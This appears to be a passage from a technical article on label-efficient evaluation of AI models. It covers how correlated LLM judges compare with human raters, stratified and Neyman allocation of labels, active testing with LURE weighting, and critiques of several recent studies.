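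On MNLI, all nine judges were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, while Kohli's model of independent judges predicted fewer than one. Their majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single judge and a predicted 94% for independent judges with the same individual error rates. Asking the judges to reason step by step made their errors slightly more alike and reduced the panel to the equivalent of 1.94 independent votes.

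Ten people also count as fewer than ten votes by this formula, because they tend to go wrong on the same difficult items. Kohli estimates that they are worth 5.8 votes on MNLI, 4.8 on SNLI and 4.0 on AlphaNLI. Using the correlations that these figures imply, the nine judges, worth about two votes, are equivalent to about 2.4 people on MNLI, 2.9 on SNLI and 3.5 on AlphaNLI. The conversion is approximate because the human figures come from simulated draws that treat all raters as interchangeable.

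### Three currencies

Labelled items, raters per item and independent votes measure different things, and there is no fixed rate for converting between them. Labelled items measure how precisely a study estimates an average, such as a model's accuracy. Raters per item measure how well a panel reproduces the spread of opinion on each question. Independent votes measure how much the judges' right-or-wrong errors overlap, which limits how much a majority vote can gain.

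The 32-judge panel can be valued in all three. For labelled items, suppose a researcher wants only the overall share of each label across a task's 1,000 items. Errors on individual items then largely cancel, leaving the panel's average tendency to over- or under-use a label. Li and colleagues report that this tendency accounts for 11.3% of the panel's squared error on MNLI, 4.8% on SNLI and 0.1% on AlphaNLI. The MNLI share amounts to a squared error of 0.022. Asking one person about each of n random items instead gives a squared error of at most (2/3)/n, so on MNLI the panel is worth no more than 30 labelled items.

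| Task | Independent votes | Raters per item, by error | Labelled items, for overall shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 2.0 | 2.3 | at most 30 |
| SNLI | 2.2 | 3.8 | at most about 150 |
| AlphaNLI | 2.0 | 3.4 | thousands |

The panel is worth fewer raters per item on AlphaNLI than on SNLI, but far more labelled items. On MNLI, multiplying 2.3 raters by 1,000 items would equate the panel to 2,300 human labels. That figure is reasonable for estimating the spread of opinion on each item, but at least 75 times too high for estimating the overall shares.

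## When the labelled examples are chosen instead of drawn at random

A label equivalent is a number of randomly drawn labels, but a developer can choose which questions an expert labels. If she can tell in advance which of the model's answers are doubtful, she can have the expert label more of those and estimate accuracy with the same error from fewer labels.

### Dividing labels between two groups

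Suppose 500 of her 1,000 questions are routine, and her model gets 98% of those right but only 50% of the other 500. Its overall accuracy is 74%, and an estimate from 40 randomly drawn labels has a standard error of 6.9 points. About half of those labels go to routine questions, where the expert nearly always marks the model's answer correct, so they add little information.

She can instead decide how many answers to mark in each group, measure the accuracy of each group separately, and weight the results by the groups' shares of the file:

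estimate = Σ Wₕ × (measured accuracy in group h)

variance = Σ Wₕ² × pₕ(1 − pₕ)/nₕ

Here Wₕ is the group's share of the questions, pₕ its true accuracy and nₕ its number of labels. The variance is lowest when nₕ is proportional to Wₕ√(pₕ(1 − pₕ)), a rule called Neyman allocation. The square root is 0.14 for the routine group and 0.50 for the hard one, so the hard group should get 3.6 times as many labels.

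| How she spends 40 labels | Routine | Hard | Standard error | Worth in random labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At random | about 20 | about 20 | 6.9 points | 40 |
| In proportion to group size | 20 | 20 | 5.8 | 57 |
| Neyman allocation | 9 | 31 | 5.1 | 75 |
| The wrong way round | 31 | 9 | 8.4 | 27 |

The table leaves out the small finite-population correction. Even the proportional split helps, because it removes the chance of drawing too many questions from one group.

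The weighting is essential. If the expert accepts all 9 routine answers and 15 of the 31 hard ones, the plain average is 24/40, or 60%. Giving each group half the weight corrects the estimate to 74%.

*Classifier Risk Estimation under Limited Labeling Resources* (2016) studied how to form such groups and divide labels between them. Fogliato, Patil and colleagues (2024), in *A Framework for Efficient Model Evaluation through Stratification, Sampling, and Estimation*, grouped images by the predicted chance that a classifier would get them right. This reduced squared error by up to tenfold on some datasets and not at all on others. Proportional allocation consistently did at least as well as random sampling. Neyman allocation sometimes did worse, because it relied on poorly calibrated predictions of each group's accuracy. The researchers recommend proportional allocation as the default.

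The developer could estimate the groups' accuracies from a small pilot, but that is also risky. If the pilot labelled two routine answers, both would be right 96% of the time, which would suggest that the group has zero variance and needs no more labels. Morikawa, Pervin and Kim (2026), in *TS-Neyman*, found that allocating labels based on such small pilots could increase the squared error more than tenfold. Their method randomly draws a variance for each group that is plausible given the labels so far, then labels a question from the group where the drawn variances imply the largest gain. On online comments grouped by a classifier's confidence, its squared error was 7% to 14% lower than that from labelling equal numbers in each group.

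### Choosing question by question

Active testing gives each question its own probability of being selected. In the version that Kossen, Farquhar and colleagues (2021) introduced in *Active Testing*, a second model, the surrogate, first predicts how likely each possible answer is to be correct. The developer uses these predictions to calculate the expected loss on each question. Loss measures how badly a model did. For accuracy, it is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, so the expected loss is the surrogate's estimate of the probability that the tested model's answer is wrong. The developer then draws a question with probability proportional to its expected loss, has the expert label it, and repeats until the budget runs out. She can also retrain the surrogate on the new labels as she goes.

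The sample now contains too many difficult questions. Farquhar, Gal and Rainforth (2021), in *On Statistical Bias In Active Learning*, derived weights that undo this:

estimated loss = (1/M) × Σ vₘℓₘ

vₘ = 1 + (N − M)/(N − m) × [ 1/((N − m + 1)qₘ) − 1 ]

N is the number of questions, M the number of labels, ℓₘ the loss on the m-th question drawn, and qₘ the probability of drawing that question from the N − m + 1 still unlabelled. If every remaining question is equally likely to be drawn, qₘ is 1/(N − m + 1) and the weight is 1. With 40 labels from 1,000 questions, the first question drawn gets a weight of 0.52 if it was twice as likely as average to be chosen, and 9.6 if it was a tenth as likely. Farquhar and colleagues call this estimate LURE. It is unbiased even if the surrogate is poor, as long as every question has some chance of being drawn.

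With a perfect surrogate, one label would be enough. Each question's weight would be inversely proportional to its loss, so their product would equal the average loss for any question drawn. A bad surrogate can make the estimate worse than random sampling, because a wrong answer that it predicted was likely to be right is rarely drawn but gets a large weight when it is. Kossen and colleagues therefore set a minimum probability of drawing each question.

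In tests on image classifiers, active testing needed about a quarter of the labels that random sampling did on the simpler datasets and about half on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes. Choosing examples by one classifier's own uncertainty worked worse than choosing at random, because a model's uncertainty is low when it is confidently wrong. Using a different model as the surrogate often helped find these mistakes.

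### Active testing of language models

Retraining a surrogate after every label takes a lot of computation when the surrogate is a large language model. In *Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models*, Berrada, Kossen and colleagues (2025) reduced the computation by putting labelled examples into the surrogate's prompt once (50 for most tasks, 5 for MMLU) and never updating it. They also used surrogates smaller than the model under test. The main models were Llama 2 with 7 and 70 billion parameters and Gemma 3 with 4 billion. The tasks were judging the sentiment of film reviews (SST-2) and financial news (FPB), separating subjective from objective sentences (Subj), detecting hate speech, and answering MMLU questions.

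Across all tasks except MMLU, and with budgets of up to 400 labels, choosing which examples to label reduced squared error by a median of 32% compared with random sampling, so one chosen label was worth about 1.5 random ones. These estimates were of average log loss (−log of the probability the model gave the correct answer), not accuracy. Log loss depends heavily on a few confident mistakes, so the gains for accuracy may differ.

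The published errors suggest that the value of chosen labels depends a lot on the pair of models. The table shows how many random labels 100 chosen ones were worth, converted from squared error in the same way. All the models had worked examples in their prompts.

| Task | 70B tested, 70B surrogate | 70B tested, 7B surrogate | 7B tested, 70B surrogate | 7B tested, 7B surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
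| FPB | 206 | 161 | 333 | 158 |
| SST-2 | 56 | 114 | 147 | 114 |
| Subj | 132 | 80 | 360 | 150 |
| Hate speech | 105 | 87 | 156 | 122 |
| MMLU | 91 | 82 | 234 | 117 |
| Average | 118 | 105 | 246 | 132 |

When a large surrogate chose which questions to label for the small model, each label was worth more than twice as much on average as a random one. When the small surrogate chose questions for the large model, there was almost no gain on average, and random labels were better on three of the five tasks. Judges' verdicts also help least with models stronger than the judges. The reported median is higher than most of these results because it includes models tested without worked examples, where the gains were mostly larger.

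The worst result, on SST-2, came from labelling errors. Berrada and colleagues inspected the 45 sentences on which the 70B model had the highest losses and found that 75% were mislabelled. The surrogate probably agreed with the model on these sentences and gave them a low chance of selection, so each one drawn carried a large weight. Even 400 chosen labels were worth only about 120 random ones. Removing the sentences with high losses solved the problem, but a developer who is still collecting labels can't do that.

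### Groups instead of individual weights

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation*, found that LURE did no better than random sampling when models wrote out their answers. They attribute this to LURE's weights on individual examples, which magnify every disagreement between the surrogate and the tested model, so they return to sampling from groups of examples.

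The surrogate answers each question ten times. Questions whose ten answers all have the same meaning form one group, and the rest are split into four groups by how much the answers vary. Questions in the less consistent groups are more likely to be labelled, but a question in the least consistent group is at most 1.7 times as likely to get a label as one in the most consistent group. Setting this up requires no labelled examples.

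| Benchmark | Surrogate and tested model | Random labels | Chosen labels for the same error |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Redux | Qwen 3.5, 4B and 9B | 200 | 144 |
| MMLU-Pro | Qwen 3.5, 2B and 4B | 340 | 266 |
| GPQA-Diamond | GPT-5.4 Nano and GPT-5.4 | 30 | 22 |
| MMBench (questions about images) | Qwen 3 VL, 2B and 4B | 80 | 68 |

On average, the method needs 22.9% fewer labels than random sampling, so a chosen label is worth about 1.3 random ones. Allocating labels better among the groups would add little. On MMLU-Redux, the method had 83.7% of the squared error of random sampling, and allocation based on the groups' true variances had 82.8%. Further gains would have to come from groups that separate right from wrong answers better.

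### A saving of 95%

In *Select, Label, Evaluate*, Purificato, Bucarelli and colleagues (2026) report a much larger saving. They compared eight selection methods on 18 datasets, twelve for text classification and two each for summarisation, tagging parts of speech and finding names. They aimed for an estimate within 1% of the result on the full test set. On IMDB film reviews, their best method stopped after 50 labels, 95% fewer than the budget of 1,000. At their assumed cost of $0.02 per label, this saves $19, while labelling all 25,000 reviews would cost $500.

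These savings are relative to using the whole budget or test set, and random sampling also saves labels by that measure. Purificato and colleagues found only small differences between the methods, including random sampling, although their own was slightly ahead at small budgets. With the same stopping rule on IMDB, random sampling cost $2 and their method cost $1. On QNLI, a set of question-and-sentence pairs, their method stopped after 100 labels, while random sampling never met the stopping rule.

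Meeting the stopping rule is also weak evidence that the estimate is accurate. Labelling stops when the weighted and unweighted estimates from the same labels differ by less than one point. Both estimates share the sampling error of those labels, so they can agree and both be wrong. Even for a model that is 95% accurate, an estimate from 50 random labels has a standard error of 3.1 points.

The study's weights, 1/(Nq), also cause a problem in small test sets. Farquhar and colleagues had shown that this formula is biased when no question can be drawn twice. For a perfect model, after 450 of 500 questions have been labelled, LURE gives an accuracy of 100% and the study's formula gives 55%, using the correct probabilities for random sampling. For 50 labels out of 25,000, the difference between the two formulas is negligible. Purificato and colleagues reject LURE because they calculate that it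 would give 172% in the 450-label case, but they keep the probability of each draw at 1/500 even when only 51 questions remain. Their procedure also adds the highest-scoring questions at each step, and no weighting can correct for questions that have no chance of selection.

### What this does to a label equivalent

If chosen labels are twice as efficient as random ones, an estimate worth 40 random labels, the average that Fu and colleagues reported, is worth only 20 chosen ones. At $4,000 a label, it then saves $80,000 instead of $160,000. Other efficiencies give other prices:

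| Case | Random labels per chosen label | Chosen labels equal to 40 random ones |
|---|---|---|
| Two-group example, best allocation | 1.88 | 21 |
| Berrada and colleagues, median | 1.47 | 27 |
| Liu and colleagues, average | 1.30 | 31 |
| Berrada and colleagues, 70B model and surrogate on SST-2 | 0.56 | 71 |

Any labels used to set up the selection also count. Berrada and colleagues' prompts contain 50 labelled examples, more than the 40 labels in question, so their method makes sense at this scale only if the developer already has those examples. Liu and colleagues' approach doesn't need them.

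She can't multiply these gains by the gains from adding a judge's scores, because both methods may use the same information. Fogliato and colleagues found that once they had grouped images by predicted accuracy, using the same predictions to adjust the estimate added almost nothing. *Prediction-Powered Active Testing* (Ashouritaklimi, Kilian and colleagues, 2026) does report a gain from combining the two, using one model to guide the selection and a stronger one to adjust the estimate. In its image tests, LURE alone did worse than random sampling, probably because its surrogate predicted the losses poorly.

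### The next model and the size of the error

Questions chosen to suit one model can be an inefficient choice for the next. Suppose the developer's new model is 98% accurate on the questions that were hard for the old one and 50% accurate on the routine ones. Her 31 labels on the hard questions and 9 on the routine ones are then worth only 27 random labels. The estimate stays unbiased if she keeps the weights, but a random sample would have served both models equally well. Berrada and colleagues also tried choosing questions by the surrogate's uncertainty alone, without running the tested model, which ties the selection less closely to that model. This worked well for the 70B model, but they did not test whether the same labels could be reused for other models.

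The error of a small weighted sample is also harder to judge. The Wilson interval assumes a simple random sample, and the variance formula for groups depends on each group's accuracy, which the developer can only estimate. If her model is 90% accurate on the routine questions, there is a 39% chance that all nine marked answers are right. In that case, she would calculate a sampling error of zero for that group, even though her overall estimate would be five points too high on average.

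Berrada and colleagues estimate the error by bootstrap, resampling the weighted losses. Their nominal 95% intervals for the squared error contained the true value 88% of the time overall and about 94% in most runs with at least 100 labels. Ashouritaklimi and colleagues point out that this bootstrap has no theoretical guarantee, because the choice of each example depends on the earlier ones. They derive an interval that allows for this dependence, but its guarantee holds only for large samples, whereas developers choose examples carefully because they can label only a few.
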